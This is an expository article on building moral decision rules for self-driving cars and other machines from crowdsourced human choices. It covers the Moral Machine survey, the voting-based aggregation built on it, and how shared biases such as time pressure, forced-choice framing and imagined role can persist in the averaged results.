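# Building moral guidelines for machines from human moral decisions, and the biases they can carry over

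## How human moral choices become rules for machines

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers, robots and other automated systems. One approach starts from what people say is right instead of searching for a correct moral theory. Researchers ask many people about moral dilemmas, fit a statistical model to the answers and use the model to guide a machine. Self-driving cars are the usual example, and the allocation of donor kidneys is another.

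Suppose a survey describes a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car holds its course, it will hit a wall and kill its three passengers, one of them a child. If it swerves, it will kill an athlete and the dog he is walking across the road against the light. Respondents choose the outcome they prefer in this crash and in others with different victims. From their answers, a programmer estimates how much it mattered to respondents that a victim was a child, was a passenger or was crossing illegally, and how much each additional death mattered. The car uses these estimates as its rule. In a crash that no respondent saw, it adds up the estimates for each option and chooses the one with the better total. The example comes from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017). They built such a system from the answers of 1.3 million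 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks people to choose between two crash outcomes.

### Why ask the public

There is no agreed list of the right moral principles for a programmer to copy into a car. Noothigattu and colleagues call this the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and propose using society's pooled opinion instead. The choice of principles can affect whom a car would save. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, would save a younger person before an older one because the younger has more life ahead. The ethics commission of Germany's transport ministry, whose position was closer to Kant's, prohibited any distinction by age. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, add that moral theories themselves rest partly on intuitions about cases, so a programmer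 who defers to theory still relies on intuitions, but only those of a few philosophers.

An aim that nearly everyone shares does not always determine what a machine should do. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. Awad, Levine and colleagues point out in *Computational ethics* that several sets of matches may reach the same maximum number of transplants while giving the kidneys to different people. Choosing between those sets requires a criterion other than the number of transplants.

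Another argument is based on legitimacy. Savulescu and colleagues hold that the public in a liberal democracy should help shape policy, and that a policy's fit with public preferences counts in its favour, though other considerations can outweigh it.

The argument from acceptance is more practical. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan observe that people who dislike a machine's ethics can refuse to use it. If ethicists agreed that cars should always minimise deaths, but buyers avoided cars that might sacrifice them, the safety benefits would be lost. Earlier survey work by the same group gives this worry some support. Of about 2,000 respondents, 76 per cent preferred cars that save the most lives, but willingness to buy, on a scale up to 100, was 50 for a car that protected its owner and family and 19 for one that would sacrifice them.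 Bonnefon and colleagues take no side on whether engineers should accommodate such preferences or try to change them, but engineers would need to know what the preferences are to do either.

None of these arguments makes the popular answer correct, and the approach's defenders mostly do not claim otherwise. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an essay by the Moral Machine team in the magazine Behavioral Scientist, proposed a "modest yet valuable" role for crowdsourced preferences as information for policymakers. The philosopher John Harris, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, rejects even that and calls the Moral Machine's work "useless". Savulescu and colleagues take a middle position. They would use public preferences as an input to deliberation but ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however strong.

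### Five steps from dilemma to rule

Building a machine's moral rules from a survey takes five steps: choosing the dilemmas, collecting people's answers, fitting a model of their preferences, aggregating those preferences, and deploying the result. Bias can enter at any step.

Survey designers decide which cases to show and which facts about the people in them to mention. The Moral Machine's crashes, for instance, vary the victims' gender and profession but leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that critics may object on both counts. The site also never asked whether a car should spare a compatriot before a foreigner, so its results could not show that preference. Savulescu and colleagues note that smaller studies have found it in many people.

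A subtler omission is the difference between acting and not acting. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes a runaway train that will kill one person unless somebody diverts it to another track, where it will kill one other person. If a programmer represents each option by its outcome alone, the two are identical, because each results in one death. Yet many people think that diverting the train is wrong. Psychologists use the term omission bias for the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Calling this a bias presupposes that it is a mistake, which many philosophers deny. The paper suggests labelling one option at each decision as the passive one, so that a model can represent the difference. Without the label, the difference will still affect the answers of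 respondents who care about it, but the model will link their choices to some other feature or treat them as random.

The second step brings in the elicitation conditions, which are all the circumstances in which an answer was given, including the time allowed, the wording, the answer options, the role the respondent had to imagine, the medium and the respondent's state. Conitzer and colleagues stress that describing the same dilemma differently, or presenting the same dilemmas in a different order, can produce consistently different responses. Savulescu and colleagues add that passing moods can also affect responses. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how humans and AI choose between patients, lists the response format as another influence on both human and AI choices.

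Some of the variation has no visible cause. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the same six pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the layout. Individuals almost never changed their answer on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but on the controversial pairs they departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant, while the second would gain 20 years and had none, along with other differences. Respondents split 53 to 47, and the average person gave their usual answer in 86 per cent of showings. Most surveys of this kind ask each question only once, so they are least reliable on close cases, where a machine most needs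 guidance.

Fitting a model turns the answers into numbers. A common method gives every feature a weight and assumes that the difference between two options settles the odds of choosing one over the other:

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Here A₁ is the value of the first feature in option A, such as the number of lives saved, and β₁ is the weight that best reproduces the respondent's choices. A weight of 0.7 on lives saved would mean that one extra life roughly doubles the odds of picking that option. The method does not account separately for the conditions under which people answered. If a short deadline led respondents to spare pedestrians more often, the fitted weight for pedestrians would be larger, and nobody could tell from the weight alone how much of it was due to the deadline.

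Aggregation combines many people's answers into one ranking, rule or model, for example by averaging or voting. Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights of all their respondents. They grant that some visitors to the Moral Machine were poorly informed or gave the dilemmas too little thought, but believe that much of the resulting noise "cancels out" when the individual models are combined. Conitzer and colleagues had already argued that individuals' idiosyncratic moral mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate", so a machine might be morally better than any one of the people it learned from.

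The word "idiosyncratic" carries that argument. Suppose each person's measured weight is the sum of what the person values (v), an error peculiar to that person (e) and an influence that pushes everyone the same way (b). The average over N people is then

average(v) + average(e) + b.

If the personal errors are independent and centre on zero, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 1.3 million respondents, it is typically less than a thousandth of the size of one person's error. The term b is a shared bias, an influence that pushes many respondents the same way, so averaging more answers does not remove it. A bigger survey makes the estimate more precise but leaves this bias in it.

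The wavering that Boerstler and colleagues found may be mostly of the harmless kind, but they measured it in individuals and did not test its aggregate effect. In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions of kidney choices and found that they changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. Some seemed to answer partly at random, while others came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over the sessions. If many people simplify in the same direction, for example by ignoring the same characteristic, their changes will add up.

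Once deployed, the rule is applied to situations that the survey did not contain. Noothigattu and colleagues intend theirs as a last resort, for use only when technical ways of avoiding the dilemma and any legal constraints have not resolved it. But the survey describes deaths as certain, whereas a real car has to act on risks, and every car with the same software applies the same weights. The weights can also become outdated. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the models' errors grew over time for participants whose answers and decision patterns were both unstable.

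### The trolley cases and the dual-process model

Most of the evidence on what sways moral choices comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one or a few people would prevent greater harm to others. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley dilemma in 1967. In the version known as the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Another version replaces the trolley with a self-driving car that must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and hit one.

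A utilitarian choice is the option with the least total harm, so pulling the lever and pushing the man both qualify. A deontological choice follows a rule against harming someone, even when this causes more total harm. Both labels describe the choice, not the reasoning behind it. A person may push the man after painfully weighing the harms or out of indifference, and an experimenter who sees only the answer will record a utilitarian choice either way.

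People accept pulling the lever far more readily than pushing the man, and the psychologist Joshua Greene uses a dual-process model to explain why. According to the model, fast emotional responses tend to produce deontological judgements, and slow controlled reasoning tends to produce utilitarian ones. On this account, pushing a man to his death triggers a strong emotional response that pulling a lever does not. If the model is right, anything that hampers controlled reasoning should make utilitarian choices rarer or slower, which matters for surveys. The theory is disputed. Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, argues that the proposed link between types of mental process and types of moral judgement rests on a misreading of the evidence. Greene himself, in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), accepts that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow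 one. He still maintains that they involve distinct emotional and rational processes, chiefly because of evidence from patients with brain lesions, and concludes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

### The warning of 2019

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) applied this psychology to the survey-based approach. They wrote that developing moral guidelines for AI from people's moral decisions "risks incorporating human predispositions in moral decision-making". They named cognitive load and emotional engagement as the most prevalent conditions known to interfere with moral judgement. Cognitive load is the demand that a second task places on working memory or attention while a person decides. Emotional engagement is the strength of feeling aroused by a dilemma or by the situation in which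 someone poses it.

Frank and colleagues relied on earlier work by Greene's group for both. Their own seven experiments varied the time limit and the role that respondents imagined themselves in. A short deadline and a second task are different manipulations, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. Frank and colleagues recommended a standardised instrument that controls for role and for hurried or deliberate answering, but acknowledged that whoever designs it could influence the results. They noted that a manufacturer could get more norm-driven, emotional responses by limiting respondents' time.

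Whether cognitive load, time pressure and emotion change people's moral choices is a separate question from whether any such change remains after those choices are combined and used to train a machine. If it does remain, a third question is whether it is a distortion or part of what people value.

Experiments can answer the question about choices as long as researchers randomly assign respondents to conditions and keep the dilemma the same. Random assignment matters because people change some of their answers even without intervention.

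Whether a bias changes the majority verdict depends on how many respondents share it and how close the decision was. A bias that shifts answers ten percentage points away from the majority reduces an 80 per cent majority to 70 per cent, but turns a 55 per cent majority into a 45 per cent minority. A system that stores weights instead of verdicts will reflect the shift in both cases. If every respondent answered under the same conditions, the data also contain no comparison group that would reveal the bias.

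Experiments alone cannot show that the change is a distortion, because that also requires a standard of good judgement. One common standard is John Rawls's idea of a considered judgement, a moral judgement made under conditions that favour judging well, such as calm, adequate information and no personal stake. Savulescu and colleagues draw on this idea when they ask survey designers to give respondents ample time to reflect and to exclude answers that depend on framing or a passing mood. Hurry and distraction make judgements worse by this standard. Emotion is harder to assess, because Rawls also wanted judges to have a sympathetic knowledge of the human interests at stake, and people probably cannot have that without feeling something.

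People's answers alone often do not show which of them are errors. Keswani and colleagues distinguish changes of mind that follow reflection, which a machine should track, from those caused by fatigue or inattention, which it should ignore. Both can look the same in a record of choices. What counts as an error also depends on the machine's purpose. Conitzer and colleagues observe that a system meant to predict human moral judgements would have to reproduce framing effects, while one meant to make coherent judgements might have to avoid them.

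## The Moral Machine and the voting system built on it

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put the Moral Machine online in June 2016 to find out what people want self-driving cars to do when a fatal crash is unavoidable. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. Noothigattu and colleagues used a subset of these decisions to build their voting system.

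### How the website collected choices

Every scenario shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, one group of characters dies, and if it swerves, another group dies. Each group has one to five members, whom the software picks from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of two pictures. Visitors cannot answer that the car should ignore the differences between the groups.

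Awad and colleagues studied nine factors. Six describe the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car stays on course or swerves, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Visitors judge scenarios in sessions of 13. Each session contains two scenarios for each of the six character factors and one with entirely random characters. A scenario about age, for example, might set a boy and a girl against an elderly man and an elderly woman. The software varies the other three factors at random in every scenario.

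Randomisation lets the researchers separate the effects of different factors. Old characters are in the car's original path as often as young ones, so a general dislike of swerving won't be mistaken for a preference about age. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that the site also randomly swaps the two pictures between left and right, in case right-handed and left-handed visitors tend to click on different sides.

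The Moral Machine has about 26 million possible scenarios, so a visitor will hardly ever see the same one twice. The data therefore cannot show how often people contradict their own earlier answers, which Boerstler and colleagues measured by repeating their kidney questions.

After the thirteenth scenario, visitors see which characters they spared and sacrificed most often and how their priorities compare with other people's. They can share this summary on social networks. Awad and colleagues hoped the site would go viral, because recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been close to impossible. But the visitors selected themselves. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not match any country's population, though they think it is arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. They also checked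 their results by reweighting the respondents to match known demographics. Reweighting can correct for having too many young visitors, for example, but not for differences between young people who chose to visit the site and those who didn't.

### What the visitors chose

To compare the nine factors, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each. It measures how much more often visitors spare characters with one attribute than characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varies. For age, the result was

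AMCE = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old) = 0.49.

Each age scenario sets a younger group against an older one, and exactly one group survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. They must therefore be about 0.745 and 0.255, which means visitors saved the younger group about three times out of four.

The AMCE does not measure the share of people who prefer to save the young. An effect of about 0.49 would arise if three quarters of visitors always saved the young and the rest always saved the old, but also if every visitor saved the young in three scenarios out of four. A politician would probably want to know which was the case, since the public is divided in the first and agrees with reservations in the second.

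The size of an effect also depends on which scenarios the site's designers include. The site later added a few scenarios with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but Awad and colleagues left these out of their main results. They estimate that giving such scenarios equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, because a factor cannot influence a choice between two groups that don't differ on it. The effects of swerving, being a passenger and crossing legally would grow. The AMCEs therefore partly reflect the designers' choice of scenarios, not only how much people care about each factor.

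The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had a moderate preference for pedestrians who crossed legally, and weaker but clear preferences for executives over homeless people, athletes over overweight people, and women over men. The weakest preference was for inaction, known as omission bias. Its AMCE was 0.06, which means visitors kept the car on course about 53% of the time. Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Visitors favored babies most, followed by girls, boys and pregnant women, and ranked criminals below dogs.

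The preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Countries | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | Between the other two on age |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
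| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

All three clusters had a similar weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a similar moderate one for people who crossed legally.

Some national differences in the survey may reflect the effects of circumstances rather than values. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to save high-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may influence people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may affect both a country's inequality and its people's answers. If the first explanation is right, a car that followed local opinion would treat rich and poor pedestrians unequally because the society around it already did. *Grounding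 Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives the harsher example of a culture that assigns less value to members of an ethnic minority. Designers who followed that culture's preferences would build its bias into their cars.

Within the sample, 492,921 people completed an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both favoured saving women, for example, although women did so more strongly. The direction of the results is therefore less likely to depend on the mix of these six characteristics among visitors. This is not evidence against a bias that everyone shares, because such a bias would appear in every subgroup.

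### A vote among 1.3 million models

The voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues dates from September 2017, a year before the survey results appeared in Nature. The Moral Machine website was originally built to understand how people make moral decisions, but the researchers realised that the answers could also be used to automate those decisions. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person.

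The voting system describes each outcome of a crash by 23 numbers. These record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 characters, and the total number of victims. They do not record whether the car swerves, so the model gives no separate weight to a voter's preference for staying on course. Since the site decided at random which group was in the car's path, this preference led voters to sacrifice each kind of victim about equally often, and the model treats it as noise.

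The next step is to fit a separate model to each voter. Noothigattu and colleagues use a random-utility model, which assumes that the value a person places on an outcome varies somewhat from one moment to the next:

U(x) = β·x + ε.

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the outcome, and β is the voter's list of weights. The product β·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The last term, ε, is a random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½. The voter picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome z is then

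P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. It converts a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 0.5 into 69 per cent and a difference of 1 into 84 per cent. Suppose a voter's weights give one outcome a score of 0.8 and the other 0.3. The model predicts that this voter would choose the first outcome in 69 per cent of such cases. A computer searches for the weights that make the voter's actual answers as probable as possible.

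Fourteen answers cannot determine 23 weights with any precision. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew, with ten features and five outcomes to choose from. The learned models led to the right group decision in 84.3 per cent of cases after 30 comparisons per voter, and in 92.4 per cent after 100. They acknowledge that 14 may be too few for accurate models of individuals. Later work on the same data, which they cite, improved the predictions by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's weights.

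A car with failed brakes has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the system combines them in advance. It averages the weights:

β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this average produces utilities as close as possible to the mean of the voters' utilities. They would have preferred the model that best reproduces the voters' rankings of outcomes, but they knew of no straightforward way to compute it.

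The vote takes place when the car meets a dilemma. The averaged model assigns a probability to every ranking of the available outcomes, and the system treats these probabilities as shares of the electorate, so a ranking with a probability of 20 per cent counts as the ballot of 20 per cent of voters. In general, the winner of an election can depend on the voting rule. Plurality voting counts only first places, the Borda count awards points according to each place on the ballot, and Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an outcome beats head to head.

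The main mathematical result of the paper is that the choice between these rules hardly matters here. Suppose outcome a has a higher average score than outcome b. Take any ranking that places a above b, and swap the two. The model never gives the swapped ranking more votes than the original. From this, Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a will do at least as well as b under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for moving up a ballot. The car can skip the election and simply

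choose the outcome x with the largest β̂·x.

They tested the combined model on 3,000 cases by comparing its choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two outcomes and in 95.1 per cent of cases with ten. These figures measure how little the system loses by averaging, not how well the individual models fit real voters or whether the voters answered under good conditions. The combined model and the individual models come from the same answers, so a bias in those answers would not affect the agreement.

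Noothigattu and colleagues call their implementation a proof of concept and attribute some of its limitations to that. They contrast the Moral Machine with a project in which some of them applied the same approach to food donations in Pittsburgh. The voters in that project were a few dozen people who knew the problem well, including volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

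### Why more voters do not remove a shared bias

Averaging many people's answers cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't reduce a bias they share. In an invented example, 1.3 million people vote and each person's random error has a standard deviation of 1. The random error in the average then has a standard deviation of 1/√1,300,000, or about 0.0009. Suppose the true average weight on a feature is +0.05, meaning that people slightly favour outcomes with that feature, but something about the survey shifts every answer by −0.10. The survey average will be −0.05, give or take 0.0009, so it will have the wrong sign even though its statistical uncertainty is very small.

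A small survey would do less harm in this case. With 100 respondents, the random part has a standard deviation of 0.1, twice the reported weight. Researchers would see that they could not tell whether the weight was positive or negative, and they would get the right sign by chance about 31 times in 100. With 1.3 million respondents, they would practically never get it. The standard error of 0.0008 on the Moral Machine's age effect describes only how much the estimate would vary if more people of the same kind answered in the same way.

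The car's decision rule then enlarges the mistake. Suppose two outcomes differ only by one unit of the feature, and bias changes the average voter's weight on it from +0.05 to −0.05. In the random-utility model, that voter then chooses the outcome with the feature 48 per cent of the time instead of 52, a change of only four answers in every hundred. But the car always takes the outcome with the higher score, so the same bias makes it reject the outcome with the feature every time, when the true weight would have made it choose that outcome every time.

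If the outcomes differ in other ways as well, the shift changes the decision only when it is larger than the gap between their total scores. Strong preferences are therefore fairly hard to erase. The conditions of the survey would have to change about 25 answers in every hundred to erase the preference for the young in the Moral Machine data, but only three in every hundred to erase the preference for inaction.

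The number b is the average shift across all voters, who need not all shift equally. If half of them shift by −0.20 and the others don't shift at all, b is still −0.10. If the others shift by +0.20 instead, the shifts cancel and b is 0.

Good design can remove a shared bias that the researchers anticipate. Millions of people might tend to click on the left-hand picture, and adding more visitors would not change that. The site places the pictures at random, so this tendency favours every kind of victim equally often. If the positions were fixed, the tendency could distort the results.

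Averaging can also under-represent a minority, even when nobody makes a mistake and everybody reports their preferences honestly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a simplified population of two groups, each with a single set of weights. In the cases they dispute, the averaged weights side with the minority less often than its share of the population would suggest, and the gap widens as the groups disagree more often. By the paper's formulas, a minority of 30 per cent that disagrees with the majority on half of all cases would win about 26 per cent of the disputed ones. If it disagreed on five cases out of six, it would win about 13 per cent.

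Feffer and colleagues study fairness to disadvantaged groups, but their geometric argument also applies to bias. If 70 per cent of respondents answered under a distorting influence and 30 per cent did not, the undistorted answers would decide fewer than 30 per cent of the disputed cases. Groups can also gain by exaggerating. Feffer and colleagues show that if both groups report strategically and reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every disputed case. As an alternative, they discuss picking one voter's weights at random, which would remove the incentive to lie, but they note that it has other fundamental shortcomings.

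### Does the forced choice create the preference?

Everyone who used the Moral Machine's main interface had to choose one group to kill. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this format made people appear to want lives treated unequally. They point out that respondents who are asked whether a car should kill men or women cannot easily show that they want it to ignore gender.

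Their first study supplied the missing comparison group. They recruited samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain, and analysed responses from 2,352 people after excluding 647 who failed attention checks. They asked which policy cars should follow on one factor at a time, rather than showing crashes that differed in several ways at once. A random half of the participants had to say, for example, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The other half could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

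Participants who were not offered the third option, equal treatment, gave answers that closely matched the Moral Machine's results, so the change of method or sample is unlikely to explain the other group's answers. On gender, 87.7 per cent of those who had to choose saved women, while 97.9 per cent of those offered equal treatment chose it. About 80 per cent of the latter group chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people over fewer.

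Perhaps people liked the third option because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray tested this in a second study of 843 Americans by rewording the option to say that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now preferred to save people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve, while the other also considered age, gender and status. The car that considered only the situation was chosen by 89.9 per cent.

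Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had forced visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians, the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias. Nobody, they argue, would conclude from this that people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

In a reply published alongside the critique, Awad and colleagues accept that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results, but they dispute that people really want equality in every case. They object to the wording of the first study, which uses the word "kill" in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. In their view, an opposite and equally valid wording would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also note that support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions between the first study and the more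 neutral second one. The two studies used different samples, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

They also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine could have ignored age. Every scenario involved at least two factors, so a visitor could decide based on another one. If millions of people had done this, the age effect would have disappeared.

Their main evidence comes from previously unpublished data from the website. After a session, visitors could set nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The midpoint of the age slider, for example, meant that young and old counted the same. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most of the strong preferences from the crash choices held up. The settings leaned clearly towards humans, larger numbers, the young and people who crossed legally. For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians and swerving,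 the most common setting was equality. Social status was the one clear mismatch, as visitors had favoured high-status characters in the crashes but asked for equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the crash choices may have revealed an implicit bias and that people would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

The slider data are weaker evidence than their quantity suggests. Each slider started at a position that the site had estimated from the visitor's own crash choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. Awad and colleagues also report results for only those visitors who moved a given slider, which are much the same. This helps, but someone who moves a slider partway to the middle may still be influenced by where it began. These visitors had also just made 13 forced choices. Bigman and Gray's participants had not, and they better represented the general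 public, but they were answering questions about abstract policies, where it is easy to sound fair.

The disagreement about age therefore remains unresolved. Awad and colleagues give two possible explanations. People may have one stable set of preferences that the methods measure differently, or they may have fragmentary and inconsistent preferences that have not yet settled, in which case there is no true weight for age that the survey could distort.

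Gender and status are less contentious, because both teams found that most people choose equal treatment when they are given that option. The voting system cannot follow that preference as long as it counts men and women, or executives and homeless people, as separate features. It would ignore gender only if it gave men and women exactly the same weight, which will almost never happen when 1.3 million fitted models are averaged. If two outcomes were otherwise equal, the car would decide by gender, however small the difference in weight. The simple remedy is to leave such features out. Bigman and Gray note that a car can value lives equally in practice by not detecting these features, and Germany's ethics commission prohibited their use.

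### Opinion as a test of ethics

Engineers can also use survey answers to test a system they built another way. If most people would save five pedestrians over one, a program passes when it does the same. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls this a category mistake. A benchmark in machine learning is a dataset and a measure of how well a program performs on it. Photographs of cats and dogs each have a correct label, but a score based on answers to trolley problems shows how closely the program agrees with people on average. Researchers who use that score as a moral benchmark are treating survey data as a stand-in for moral facts.

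LaCroix's argument rests on what philosophers use dilemmas for. Foot introduced the trolley problem while writing about abortion because she wanted a case on which readers had fewer settled opinions, not because she wanted to find out what to do about trolleys. Philosophers change one detail of such a case at a time until people's intuitions change, and then ask what explains the difference. They reach a conditional conclusion that if people have certain intuitions, a particular principle explains why. A dilemma is designed to have no clear solution, so it has no right answer for a program to give.

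One response is that there may be no moral facts beyond what people accept, in which case agreement with the public is the closest anyone can get to measuring ethical behaviour. LaCroix grants this but thinks it misses the point, because researchers often present a sociological finding as if it were a moral one. LaCroix also worries that companies could advertise a car as ethical because it scored well on trolley problems.

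The objection applies less to Noothigattu and colleagues than LaCroix implies. They claim only that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* notes that they never directly equate a credible decision with an ethical one. But LaCroix identifies a real danger when answers are biased. If hurried respondents supplied the data, a program that reproduced the effects of their hurry would score higher than one that corrected for those effects.

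The Moral Machine's creators asked for less than their critics sometimes suppose. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences", and that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy. They had written this before Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) published their letter to Nature, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Awad and colleagues do not endorse valuing some people above others. They advise officials to know what the public thinks before overruling it. For instance, a government that refuses to give children priority should be ready to explain why, and to face the backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

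Even so, Awad and colleagues hoped for machines that would "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community settles on, which makes it important how the community chooses them. In the accepted manuscript of their paper, they wrote that they hoped the experiment would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations. They also thought preferences might change once self-driving cars had killed real people, whose names and faces the public would know.

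## Seven studies of hurry and personal perspective in self-driving car dilemmas

Visitors to the Moral Machine can take as long as they like over each crash, and they judge it as outsiders. Frank and colleagues adapted the site's pictures to test whether people choose differently when they have only a few seconds to decide, or when they imagine being one of the possible victims. They ran six studies online and a seventh in a laboratory in Denmark.

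Each online respondent judged a single crash, in which a self-driving car had to kill either a pedestrian or its own passenger. Two pictures showed the possible outcomes, and respondents clicked on the one they thought a car should be programmed to bring about. Frank and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three roles. Some imagined being the passenger and others the pedestrian, and both groups saw a picture of that person. The rest imagined watching the scene and saw no picture of an observer. In Studies 1 to 4, people were also randomly given either 5 or 30 seconds to answer, while a timer counted down. The researchers treated answers under the short deadline as intuitive and answers under the long one as deliberate.

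### What the short deadline changed

In Study 1, 21.5 per cent of hurried respondents chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 per cent of unhurried ones. The odds of that choice (the share who made it divided by the share who did not) were 0.27 in the hurried group and 0.57 in the unhurried group, an odds ratio of about 0.48. After adjusting for role, age, gender and driving habits, Frank and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.44 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.65).

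The imagined role made a smaller difference. People who imagined being the pedestrian chose the pedestrian's death in 22.8 per cent of answers, compared with 30.7 per cent for observers and 32.4 per cent for people who imagined being the passenger. Self-interest had a limited effect, since two thirds of those in the passenger's role chose the passenger's death.

In Study 1 the car was heading for the pedestrian, so people who wanted it to change course, whatever the result, would also have spared the pedestrian. In Study 2 the car was therefore heading for a barrier and would kill its passenger unless it swerved into the pedestrian. Respondents chose much as before. The odds ratio for the change of path was 0.87, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.16, and Frank and colleagues concluded that the car's default path did not explain the preference for sparing pedestrians. The interval is still compatible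 with an omission bias as weak as the one in the Moral Machine data.

In Study 3 the car was still heading for the barrier but had a second adult inside, which made killing the pedestrian the utilitarian choice. In Study 4 the second passenger was a child. The table gives the percentage who chose to kill the pedestrian or pedestrians, with hurried respondents first and unhurried ones second. Its last row comes from the laboratory study.

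| Study | Pedestrian's role | Passenger's role | Observer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one passenger, car heading for the pedestrian | 17.5 / 28.7 | 23.1 / 42.2 | 23.8 / 38.1 |
| 2: one passenger, car heading for the barrier | 17.0 / 24.2 | 22.0 / 41.3 | 22.4 / 29.1 |
| 3: two adult passengers | 4.3 / 60.0 | 28.8 / 50.0 | 26.4 / 42.2 |
| 4: an adult and a child | 11.5 / 56.6 | 34.4 / 50.0 | 34.0 / 57.4 |
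| 7: laboratory, 28 different crashes | 32.1 / 43.1 | 54.9 / 57.9 | 38.8 / 49.6 |

Hurried respondents chose the pedestrian's death less often in all 15 comparisons. The widest gap, 4.3 per cent against 60.0, was in Study 3 among people who imagined being the pedestrian. The six groups in that study averaged about 48 people, so 4.3 per cent probably means two people. Study 4 found a similar gap among people in the same role, which makes a fluke less likely. Replacing an adult passenger with a child had no detectable effect, and parents of young children answered much like everyone else.

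### A seat, a traffic light and a laboratory

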